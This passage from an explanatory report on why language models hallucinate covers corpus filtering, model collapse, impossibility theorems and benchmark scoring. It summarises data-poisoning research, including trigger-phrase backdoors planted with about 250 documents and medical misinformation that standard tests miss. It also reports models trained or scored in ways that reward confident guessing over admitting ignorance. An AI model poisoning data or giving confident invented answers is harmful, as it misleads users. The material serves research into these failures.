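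TruthfulQA covers famous misconceptions, which are unusually easy to correct because fact-checkers and encyclopaedias have debunked most of them at length. A larger corpus therefore contains more of the corrections too. But a false date on a page about an obscure composer is unlikely to have a published correction.

### Why no filter can guarantee a clean corpus

Developers could try to remove falsehoods before training by having a program check every claim. Suppose a corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains 300 billion factual claims, or about one for every 50 tokens. Suppose also that 1% of the claims are false, and that the program judges both true and false claims correctly 99% of the time.

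The corpus starts with 3 billion falsehoods. The checker misses 1% of them, so 30 million remain. It also wrongly deletes 1% of the 297 billion true claims, so it removes as many true claims as false ones, about 3 billion of each.

The filter would still cut the share of false claims from one in 100 to about one in 10,000 while removing only 1% of the true ones, but some falsehoods would remain in the corpus.

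A second checker can reduce either kind of mistake, but only by increasing the other. The figures for two checkers are based on the assumption that the checkers make mistakes independently.

| Filter | Falsehoods left | True claims deleted |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30 million | 3 billion |
| Two checkers, delete if either objects | 300,000 | 5.9 billion |
| Two checkers, delete only if both object | 60 million | 30 million |

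In practice, two checkers would share many mistakes. If both are language models trained on similar web text, they will tend to accept the same misconceptions and reject the same surprising truths, so adding checkers helps less than one would expect from the table.

Filtering also becomes less efficient as the corpus gets cleaner. With this checker, the filter would delete more true claims than false ones if fewer than 1% of the claims were false, and about ten true claims for every false one if only 0.1% were. There seems to be no reliable measurement of the real share of false claims. Mohsin and colleagues cite a figure of 2–3% for common collections of web text, but don't explain how it was measured.

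Accuracy of 99% is also optimistic. Lin, Hilton and Evans gave an outside researcher a true and a false answer to each of 100 TruthfulQA questions, and the researcher disagreed with them on 7 about which answer was true. They suspected that some of the disagreements were the researcher's mistakes, perhaps from lack of time. A program checking 300 billion claims would have far less time for each one. Even at a tenth of a cent per claim, checking them would cost $300 million.

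#### Rare facts

A checker is likely to be least reliable on rare facts. It can compare a claim about the capital of Peru with thousands of other documents, but the birthday of a minor official may appear in only one. Zhang and colleagues note that no authoritative source covers every factual statement, and that choosing the best source for a particular question is difficult.

Suppose that 30 billion of the 300 billion claims concern rare facts, that 1% of these are false, and that the checker is right about them only 80% of the time. It would leave 60 million falsehoods about rare facts alone, twice as many as the first calculation left in the whole corpus. It would also delete about 6 billion true claims, a fifth of the true claims about rare facts. Strict filtering can therefore stop a model from repeating some falsehoods but cause it to invent others, because the model cannot learn a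 fact once the checker has deleted its only mention.

#### Disputed and changing facts

Some claims have no settled answer for the checker to apply. Historians disagree about the death tolls of many wars, and governments disagree about where some borders run. A developer can keep every version in the corpus, or choose one and remove the others. Keeping every version risks a model that gives different answers to the same question when it is worded differently.

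Even a short, carefully written list of facts needs revising. *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025) checked all 817 TruthfulQA questions against official and other sources and updated 238 entries (29%) because correct answers were missing or out of date.

Filtering can't prevent errors about facts that change after training. Even a perfect checker could approve a page naming a country's president, and an election after training could make the page false. The model would keep giving the old name until its developer retrained it or let it look up the answer.

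### Why true statements usually win

A few falsehoods in a corpus need not produce many false answers. If 90% of the relevant sentences name Canberra as the capital of Australia and 10% name Sydney, a calibrated base model gives Canberra a probability of about 90%. It would answer "Sydney" about one time in ten if it picked words at random according to their probabilities, but never if it always gave its most probable answer.

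More data can help even when the new text is no more accurate than the old, because correct mentions of a fact can outnumber wrong ones. Suppose each mention has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and all the wrong mentions give the same wrong answer. A model that gives the majority answer is wrong 10% of the time when the fact appears once in its training data, 2.8% when it appears three times, 0.9% when it appears five times, and about 0.03% when it appears 11 times.

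Mohsin and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that the share of false examples in the training data sets a minimum for the hallucination rate, however much data a developer adds. That would be true of a model that repeated falsehoods as often as its training text does, but not of one that gives the most common answer, as long as most mentions of each fact are correct.

That condition fails in three main situations:

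- **People copy the same error.** A thousand websites that repeat one mistaken article count as a single independent source, but the model sees a thousand mentions. Adding more web text may only add more copies.
- **The fact is rare.** If a corpus mentions a fact only once and the mention is wrong, the falsehood has a majority of 100%.
- **The question resembles the false text.** People who know that breaking a mirror is harmless seldom write about it, so most sentences about the consequences mention bad luck. The model predicts what usually follows the words in the question, whatever the rest of the corpus implies.

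A common association can also overwhelm a rare fact even when nothing in the training text is false. In an example from OpenAI, GPT-4 was asked about an American rock singer named Elvis who is the son of an actor. It chose Presley, which follows "Elvis" in far more text than the correct answer, Perkins. Sadi and colleagues describe the same weakness, though they did not test this part of their account.

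### How little false text can matter

A tiny share of a corpus can change a model's behaviour. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) shows that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made the resulting models more likely to produce harmful medical statements. In one case, where the false text was about vaccines, harmful content rose by 4.8%.

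The affected models did as well as unaffected ones on standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would not have noticed the problem. The researchers also built a screening program that compared models' medical statements with a database of established relationships. It caught about 92% of the harmful content.

The other study, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, was *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). It found that about 250 documents were enough to plant an unwanted behaviour in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but the extra text did not dilute the effect, and about the same number of documents was enough.

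In that experiment, however, the models learned to produce gibberish whenever they saw a particular trigger phrase, not to repeat a false claim. The phrase appeared nowhere else in the corpus, so adding ordinary text could not teach them to respond to it differently. Someone trying to teach a model that Sydney is the capital of Australia would have to compete with a huge number of pages that name Canberra, and would presumably need more documents as the corpus grew, though the experiment did not test this.

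The medical study can be understood in a similar way. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, which could be a substantial part of the text on a narrow medical question. For any one question, the balance of true and false text on that subject matters more than the overall share of falsehoods. A filter's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to safety, because the few falsehoods it misses could all concern the same obscure drug.

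### Models can learn which sources are reliable

A model can give some sentences more weight than others. To predict text well, it has to distinguish between kinds of documents, because the same sentence will continue differently in an encyclopaedia than on a conspiracy forum. Several experiments suggest that models can use such differences to select what they store and what they repeat.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in their research on how much models can store. One-eighth of their training text was useful biographies, which the models saw many times. The rest was junk, biographies of so many other invented people that the models had little chance of learning any of them. When the models saw each useful biography 100 times, the junk reduced the amount they stored from the useful biographies by a factor of about 20.

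The researchers then added the same label to the start of every useful biography, much as a web address identifies a page from Wikipedia. The amount the model stored rose about tenfold, and when training repeated each useful biography 300 times, the label entirely removed the harm from the junk. The model evidently learned to use the label to identify text worth storing, although the researchers had not told it what the label meant.

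The junk in this experiment was useless but did not contradict the useful text. The experiment therefore shows that source labels can protect a model's capacity, but it does not test whether they help a model choose between a true statement and a false one.

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, came closer to testing that choice. They fine-tuned models on statements about what invented names referred to. Statements with one tag agreed with the other training examples, while statements with a different tag did not. When the models were later trained on new statements with each tag, they learned those with the reliable tag more readily, even though the training data contained no direct evidence about whether the new statements were true.

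Real text seldom carries such a clear tag, but style and subject may serve a similar purpose. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposed that models group together writers who tend to be truthful. It found that a model's internal activity indicated whether its answer would be truthful before it began writing. Training the model on true answers about some topics also made it more truthful about others. Both results fit the idea that the model had learned a general way of writing like a reliable source, and that post-training can encourage it to write that way.

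Developers can make sources easier for a model to recognise. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web address before its text for most of the training. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched an ordinarily trained one while using a third less data. Labelling a prompt as text from an invented quiz site also improved the finished model's answers to common-knowledge questions. Labelling sources takes much less work than checking every claim, and it doesn't delete any rare facts.

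A source's reliability is only an average across its claims. A respected newspaper can repeat a misconception, an old textbook may be accurate except where later research has corrected it, and the only correct account of a local event may be a badly written blog post. People who want to spread misinformation can also imitate the style of a medical journal. A model that has learned to associate that style with accuracy would then be more likely to reproduce the misinformation.

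### Text written by earlier models

Text from language models is harder to clear of falsehoods because it is fluent and often looks like the work of a careful writer. If someone published a date that a model invented, a later model would learn it like any other statement. If other websites copy the date, it can become more common than the correct one.

Model-written text can also do harm by omitting information. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the previous one (*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, *Nature*, 2024). Rare content disappeared first. Later models produced increasingly repetitive and meaningless text, and the ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

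A simple calculation shows why rare facts disappear first. Suppose each generation's corpus is a random sample of statements from the previous corpus and is the same size. A fact that appears once has about a 37% chance of being absent from the next corpus. The chance that it has disappeared after five generations is about 73%, compared with about 4% for a fact that starts with ten mentions. A fact that has disappeared can't return, because each corpus is drawn only from the one before. This loss occurs even if every model reproduces the proportions in its training text perfectly, and real models tend to over-represent common content.

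#### Mixing in human text

The experiment in *Nature* was an extreme case, because developers don't throw away all their human text each time they train a model. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every generation, performance declined much less.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the effects of replacing old text and adding to it. For a simple linear model, they proved that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each new dataset replaces the last. If the datasets accumulate, the first generation contributes 1 unit of error, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and so on, so the total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the first. In their experiments with language models, accumulating data also avoided the collapse.

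Accumulation suits rare facts because the original mentions stay in the corpus. But limiting how bad a model can get doesn't ensure that more data will improve it. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, showed mathematically that even a small fixed share of generated text that differs systematically from human text can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Such a plateau would be a serious problem for anyone hoping to end hallucination with enough data, even if the model never collapsed.

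These results apply to generated text that nobody has checked or selected, not to methods such as Active Reading, which start from a reliable source.

#### How much of the web models have written

Recent estimates suggest that many new web pages contain model-written text. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite estimated from a sample of 65,000 English-language articles that models were writing about half of new articles by November 2024, after which the share levelled off. Ahrefs, which makes search-marketing software, analysed 900,000 pages that were new in April 2025. It detected some model-written text in 74% of them, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely model-written.

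The two figures differ partly because the 74% includes pages that a person wrote and a model edited. Both also depend on detection software, which can mistake human writing for a model's, or a model's for a human's. A page written with a model's help can still be accurate. Graphite also found that articles written mostly by models seldom appeared in Google's search results, so a developer who favours prominent pages would collect fewer of them.

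The share of model-written text in a whole training corpus is probably much lower, because most corpora include many years of older pages. Developers can use archives of the web from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when language models wrote very little of it. But those archives contain nothing about later events, so for recent facts developers have to rely on newer pages, where model-written text is most common.

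## Would unlimited error-free text be enough in principle?

Unlimited error-free text could in principle make wrong answers as rare as a developer wants, as long as users ask the kinds of questions the text covers, but it could not produce a model that answers every possible question correctly. Theorems support both claims, but people who call hallucination mathematically inevitable usually cite only the theorem behind the second.

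### A truth built to contradict every model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that gives one answer to each question. A "ground truth" assigns each question a single correct answer, and a model hallucinates if any of its answers differs from the ground truth. The model's developer can train it on any finite number of correct examples.

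The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor introduced to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It can be pictured as an endless table with a row for every model and a column for every question. Each stage of training has its own row, so the same model is in one row after a million examples and in another after two million. Here is the corner of such a table, with whole numbers as answers.

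| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **4** | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Model 2 | 4 | **1** | 2 | 6 |
| Model 3 | 8 | 1 | **5** | 9 |
| Model 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | **3** |
| Truth A | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Truth B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Truth A adds one to each number on the diagonal, shown in bold, so Model 1 is wrong about question 1, Model 2 about question 2, and so on. Truth B makes every model wrong infinitely often. Its answer to question 3, for example, is the smallest positive number that none of Models 1 to 3 gave. Each model is therefore wrong about the question with its own number and every question after it. More training doesn't help, because it only moves a model to another row, which also contains errors.

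But this truth was invented to disagree with the models' answers. The proof gives no reason to think that facts about real birthdays or capital cities follow the same pattern. It also doesn't show how often errors occur, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach offers little insight into probabilities. The proof allows for a model that is right about the first billion questions and wrong about all the rest, which people might never ask.

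Xu and colleagues also list real tasks that are too hard for current models, such as writing out every string of n letters using a two-letter alphabet. There are 2^n such strings, or about 10^15 when n is 50, and existing models' computation grows too slowly with input length to list them all. This is a limit on computation, so more training text would not remove it.

### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

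In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the diagonal argument and prove a stronger version, in which every possible model gives wrong answers under the same truth. They also prove that, with enough good data, a suitable training method can bring the probability of a wrong answer arbitrarily close to zero, whatever the truth is.

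Both theorems can hold because an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth has infinitely many errors, but users would encounter one only about once in a million questions.

The training method in the proof simply memorises every question in the training data with its answer, and returns a blank for any other question. As the data grows, the chance that a user asks something new falls towards zero. This chance is the missing mass behind the singleton bound, which applies to finite data. Suzuki and colleagues count a blank as a hallucination because it isn't an acceptable answer. Most users would call it an abstention, and by that standard the memoriser never hallucinates, so more data only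 lets it answer more questions.

The proof assumes that the training questions come from the same distribution as the users' questions. If users ask about something new, such as an event after training, the guarantee no longer holds.

The amount of data needed could also be enormous. There are about 4 × 10^28 different 20-character strings made from 26 letters and a space, while the whole web contains about 3 × 10^15 tokens. Suzuki and colleagues show that, in the worst case, no method could manage with much less data. They don't conclude that real models need this much, because real language has patterns that a model can exploit. They claim only that if a model hallucinates often enough to cause practical problems, the cause must be its data or its algorithm, since the diagonal argument can't explain how often errors happen.

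### Learning from true statements alone

Pretraining on error-free text shows a model only true statements. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) asked whether a learner could use such examples to produce new true statements without ever being wrong. In their setting, the set of true statements is one of an infinite list of candidate sets, each of which is also infinite. An opponent picks the true set and reveals its statements one at a time, in any order, as long as each one eventually appears. The learner must respond with true statements it hasn't seen, and it is never told whether it is right.

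Mark Gold in 1967 and Dana Angluin in 1980 showed that learners in this position usually can't work out which candidate is true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that such learners can still learn to produce only true statements. For any such list, their learner stops making errors after some finite number of examples.

Their illustration uses numbers in place of statements. Each candidate is an evenly spaced series of whole numbers that continues forever, either upwards or in both directions. If the learner sees 5 and 12, the true series could contain every seventh number or every whole number. Either way, it must include 19, 26 and 33, so the learner can safely produce those.

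For more complicated lists, the main danger is a candidate that contains all the true statements and some false ones. True examples can never contradict it, so a learner that adopted it would never give it up. Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoid this by looking for candidates that fit every example so far and lie entirely inside each earlier candidate on the list that also fits. The true candidate eventually joins this nested series and stays in it. Every later member contains only true statements, so the learner generates from the last one it has reached.

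The learner cannot detect when it has become reliable, and for infinite lists the theorem gives no general limit on how long that takes. Its output may also come from an ever narrower range of true statements.

#### Validity against breadth

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, asked whether a model could avoid this narrowing. They wanted a model with both validity (it produces only true statements) and breadth (it can produce all the true statements it hasn't seen). They proved that, for most lists of candidates, no model that generates text token by token can achieve both, however many true examples it sees. Later papers extended the result to other kinds of generator.

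Suppose a model is learning a number series from examples that so far include every whole number from −10 to 50. The true series might start at −10, or it might have no lowest number. A model with breadth must be able to produce −11 if the series continues downwards, but −11 is an error if the series starts at −10. More examples can lower the smallest number seen, but the same doubt then applies to the next number down. Similarly, a corpus might describe twelve symphonies by a composer without making clear whether there was a thirteenth.

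The general proof works by contradiction. If a model could produce exactly the true statements, one could test any statement by checking whether the model could produce it. Comparing the results with each candidate would eventually identify the true one, but Gold and Angluin had shown that this is impossible for these lists.

Kalavasis and colleagues show that validity and breadth are both achievable for any list of this kind if the learner also sees false statements labelled as false. The learner can go through the candidates in order and drop each one that an example contradicts. An example marked as false will eventually rule out any candidate that is too large, so the learner no longer gets stuck on it. In the number example, the learner eventually sees −11 either as a member of the series or marked as an error.

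Kalavasis and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback in post-training could reduce hallucination without narrowing a model's output. Error-free text includes some denials, such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", but writers deny only a few of the falsehoods a model could invent.

Breadth is a much stronger requirement than most users would make, since an assistant can be useful without being able to produce every true statement. Kalavasis and colleagues cite an algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei that eventually makes no errors while still covering a non-trivial fraction of true statements. The theorem by Kalavasis and colleagues doesn't show how often a broad model must be wrong, and they leave open how much breadth a model would gain by accepting a given rate of hallucination.

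### Do the "fundamental limits" follow from the theorems?

Mohsin and colleagues combine several theorems into a broader claim that hallucination is intrinsic to any system that learns to answer open-ended questions. Some of their practical conclusions go beyond what the theorems prove.

They give their own version of the diagonal argument and conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". That doesn't follow, because infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. The proof also contains a slip. To make every model fail infinitely often, the truth has to contradict each one infinitely many times. The proof uses the remainder after dividing k by k + 1 to choose which model to contradict on question k, but that remainder is always k, so the truth contradicts each model only once. The theorem still holds, because Xu and colleagues prove it correctly.

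Their next argument concerns a real problem, determining whether a program will eventually stop. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can do this correctly for every program and input. Mohsin and colleagues show that a model that always answers yes or no must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of corrections and solve the problem, which Turing had shown to be impossible.

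But the theorem assumes that the model can't abstain. A system could avoid all false answers by running each program for a minute, reporting that it stops if it does, and otherwise saying "I don't know". Mohsin and colleagues point out that users do ask whether a loop in their code will end. Turing's result rules out a single method that works for every program, but many individual loops are easy to settle.

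They also argue that a model of fixed size can't store an unlimited number of facts. This is correct and fits the measured capacity of about two bits per parameter. However, a developer with unlimited text could also build a larger model, and any finite collection of facts would fit in a large enough model.

Their last theorem concerns the number of training examples needed to learn m unrelated yes-or-no facts. Apart from a constant factor, they put the minimum at:

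- examples = (m ÷ ε²) × ln(m ÷ δ)

Here ε is the acceptable error rate and δ is the acceptable chance that training fails to reach it. The paper concludes that eliminating hallucination about arbitrary facts would take "exponential data". But by its formula, doubling the number of facts only slightly more than doubles the number of examples required.

The formula also overstates how much data is needed when the text contains no errors. If a million facts are equally common, about 18 million randomly chosen examples have a 99% chance of including every one. A model that memorised those examples would make no errors about these facts, yet the formula's minimum grows without limit as ε approaches zero. Rare facts are still hard to learn in practice because text mentions facts very unevenly and models need many exposures to each one, but the theorem includes neither factor.

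### Questions that no text can answer

Even an unlimited corpus can contain only what people have written down. Nobody recorded what most farmers ate for breakfast on a given day in 1850, and no text yet reports who will win an election ten years from now. Mohsin and colleagues note that any finite corpus covers a vanishing share of all facts if the number of facts is unlimited. But that calculation counts every fact equally, and users ask about some facts far more than others.

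Other questions have no direct answer because of their phrasing. "When was the Treaty of Paris signed?" is ambiguous, because several treaties have that name. "In which year did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has a false premise, since she won only two. More text can help with false premises, because an accurate biography lists both prizes. But a model might learn this and still give a year for a third, especially if its training text has few examples of people rejecting a question.

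A model can respond to each of these questions without saying anything false. It can say that nobody recorded the breakfast, that the election hasn't happened, or that Curie won two prizes, and ask which treaty the user means. Suzuki and colleagues treat the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, the same way. The standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove it, and saying so is an acceptable answer.

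A model can also fail on questions that its training text answers. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one out. For example, the description might fit both Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi, and the added fact might be that the physicist did not formulate special relativity. Across 2,925 questions, error rates in one version of the test ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. The models often chose the wrong scientist even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

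Hu and colleagues suggest that the common association between Einstein and relativity outweighs the detail that determines the answer, much as Presley outweighed Perkins in OpenAI's Elvis example. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it. If the explanation is right, error-free text would not prevent such mistakes.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

OpenAI's position, as Kalai and colleagues put it, is that a model that can decline to answer need not hallucinate. Xu and colleagues agree that a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering, but they argue that if it answers any question outside its training data, one can construct a ground truth in which that answer is wrong.

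This reply is mathematically correct, but it is a weak objection to a model that abstains selectively. A calculator correctly answers sums that nobody has entered before, and its answers remain correct in ordinary arithmetic even if someone defines a different arithmetic in which they are wrong. The stronger objection to relying on abstention is practical. A model has to detect when it is likely to be wrong, and one that confidently chooses Einstein over Fermi would not abstain.

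The table sorts the theorems by the three readings of "eliminate".

| Reading | Results against it | Results in favour |
|---|---|---|
| The model never gives a false answer | Xu and colleagues, if it must answer everything; Kalavasis and colleagues, if it learns only from true examples and must have full breadth | Kleinberg and Mullainathan, after enough examples and possibly with narrow output |
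| False answers are too rare to matter | The singleton bound, for calibrated base models and finite text | Suzuki and colleagues, with enough representative text |
| The model never gives a false answer without a warning | None | None directly |

The last row is nearly empty because, in these theorems, a false answer is an error whether or not the model expressed doubt. They therefore leave open whether a model could learn to give reliable warnings. Unlimited text would not guarantee that a model would learn this, for the same reason that examples of "I don't know" don't teach a base model when to abstain.

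## Do training and scoring reward models for guessing?

Most popular tests of language models reward guessing over admitting ignorance. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers has made models abstain less. It is less clear how much public leaderboards contribute to guessing by commercial models, because companies that face the same leaderboards have released models with very different abstention rates.

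### Why guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Two lines prove that a guess never scores worse than an abstention:

- An abstention always scores 0.
- A guess scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, which is at least 0.

Kalai and colleagues add that if a question has a finite number of plausible answers and at least one is correct, the best guess has some chance of being right, so abstaining is strictly worse than guessing.

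The proof doesn't depend on how much the model knows. Training on more text makes a guess more likely to be right on many questions, but the highest-scoring strategy is still to answer all of them. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right gives wrong answers to the other 10%. Web search doesn't change the incentive, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

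Examiners have long discouraged guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Some Indian entrance exams do this, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. If a wrong answer costs L points, then:

- expected score of a guess = p − (1 − p) × L

This is positive only when p is greater than the threshold t = L ÷ (1 + L). The table shows what a model should do if it is 40% sure of its answer.

| Error penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score of a guess | Better choice |
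|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.4 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | Abstain |
| 3 | 75% | 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 | Abstain |

An examiner can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 point for a correct answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. If t is 0.75, answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 75% sure.

### What the popular tests reward

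In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations used by four well-known leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including multiple-choice exams, mathematics problems and SWE-bench, where a software repair counts only if the program passes its tests.

The tenth, WildBench, uses real conversations with users, and a language model grades each response from 1 to 10. "I don't know" can probably earn only a few points. Under the grading instructions, a response that doesn't meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. A made-up answer that sounds helpful could therefore score higher than an honest "I don't know."

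Language models also grade several of the other tests, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics. These grading errors also reward models for writing confident, detailed answers.

Ten evaluations are a small part of the field, since HELM alone contains hundreds. One of these, a test of social bias, has many questions for which "I don't know" is the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues focused on the best-known leaderboards because those get the most attention. Companies publish scores on the same tests. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

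### How scoring changes the ranking

The *Nature* paper also compares GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. OpenAI's figures near the start of this report cover the same two models, with GPT-5-mini listed as gpt-5-thinking-mini, but the percentages differ because the researchers reran the test. They ran it both with the usual questions and with an added instruction to make a best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

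| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score with L = 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Correct when told to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |
| Wrong when told to guess | 76.7% | 79.3% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini by almost five points, but a penalty of one point per error (L = 1) puts GPT-5-mini ahead by more than 51. Even a penalty of a tenth of a point would put GPT-5-mini ahead. Both models score below zero at L = 1, so a program that always abstained would beat them.

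The last two rows show that o4-mini's lead in accuracy came from guessing. When both models had instructions to guess, GPT-5-mini became slightly more accurate than o4-mini. It attempted about 62% more of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only about six points. If its other answers stayed the same, only about one in 11 of the extra guesses was right, so it had been abstaining on questions it was very likely to get wrong.

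Kalai and colleagues call a test an open rubric if the model is given the scoring for errors and abstentions. A closed rubric may use the same scoring, but the model isn't given it. In their preprint, they point out that when the penalty for errors isn't stated, a model that abstains often and one that guesses often can each score better at a different penalty. Stating the penalty lets one model do well at every penalty by guessing more when it is low and abstaining more when it is high.

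### Testing a simple remedy on four models

A technique that reduces hallucination can lower a model's accuracy, which gives developers a reason not to adopt it. To show this, Kalai and colleagues tested a consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether the answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise.

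Asking a model the same question again can expose an invented answer, because the model will often invent a different one the next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. This check can't catch an error that the model makes consistently.

Each cell in the table gives two scores, first without the check and then with it, where 100 is perfect. The researchers used default settings, so the table isn't a fair comparison of companies.

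| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The error rate is the difference between the first two scores. With a closed rubric, the check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from 28% to 9%, GPT-5's from 44% to 14%, Grok 4's from 47% to 15%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 30% to 20%. It also reduced every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer judged on accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two to four errors for every correct answer it lost.

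With an open rubric, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty the researchers tried. At L = 0, however, the instructions told the models never to abstain, so each model chose the better of its two answers instead of comparing them for consistency. The result shows that a developer can adapt a technique to a stated rubric, but not that abstaining more ever improves accuracy.

Scoring with a penalty favoured the check even when the models weren't told about the penalty, as the second column of scores shows. For a developer choosing between techniques, the penalty therefore mattered more than telling the model about it. Stating the penalty helped models that weren't using the check. At L = 1, it raised Grok 4's score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, so both models could hold back some of their bad guesses when they were told about the penalty.

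The models still answered too often, though. With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check. Either they answered questions when their confidence was below the level the instructions required, or their confidence was higher than their accuracy justified.

### Rewards during training

Unlike a leaderboard score, which measures a finished model, a training reward changes the model directly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer against a known solution. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) gives the standard reward as 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise, the same rule as in the two-line proof.

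Suppose a model responds to a question ten times during training. It abstains seven times, guesses wrongly twice and guesses correctly once. Only the correct guess earns a reward, so training makes that response more likely and the other nine less likely. If none of the ten responses is correct, they all earn zero, and training does not favor the abstentions over the wrong guesses. Over thousands of difficult questions, the model can learn to always attempt an answer.

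Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect in four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions.

In one problem, someone erases a number from a series of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. If the series starts at 1, the erased number must be 7. Without the starting number, other answers also fit. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

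Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The share declined fell for all four models on all three test sets, including one of factual questions such as where all aliens are located. Replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, and rewarding the model for declining them, largely prevented the fall in most models.

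These models were small and rarely abstained even before training. Recognising that a mathematics problem is missing a detail is also different from recognising that one doesn't know a person's birthday. But the researchers compared the same models before and after training, which makes this much better evidence of cause than a comparison between companies' products.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) reports a similar result for Tülu, an open model family whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. The stage with right-or-wrong rewards made the model worse at abstaining when it should. Training for reasoning had the same effect in other models, even though it made their answers more accurate. Larger models weren't better at abstaining, which gives little reason to expect scale to solve the problem.

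Right-or-wrong rewards also affect how confident a model is in its answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that this training makes models excessively confident in their wrong answers, and argued that improving accuracy and improving calibration require conflicting changes to a model's parameters. But their method, which separates the two goals, improved calibration without reducing accuracy. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports a method that improved both together in mathematics and programming. The conflict therefore seems to depend on how developers combine the goals.

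Changing only the reward can also make a model more or less cautious. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compares rewards that depend on how confident the model says it is. The trained models tended to be overconfident or underconfident, whichever the reward was designed to favour.

### Training on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, the reward model, learns from people's ratings to predict which answers they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

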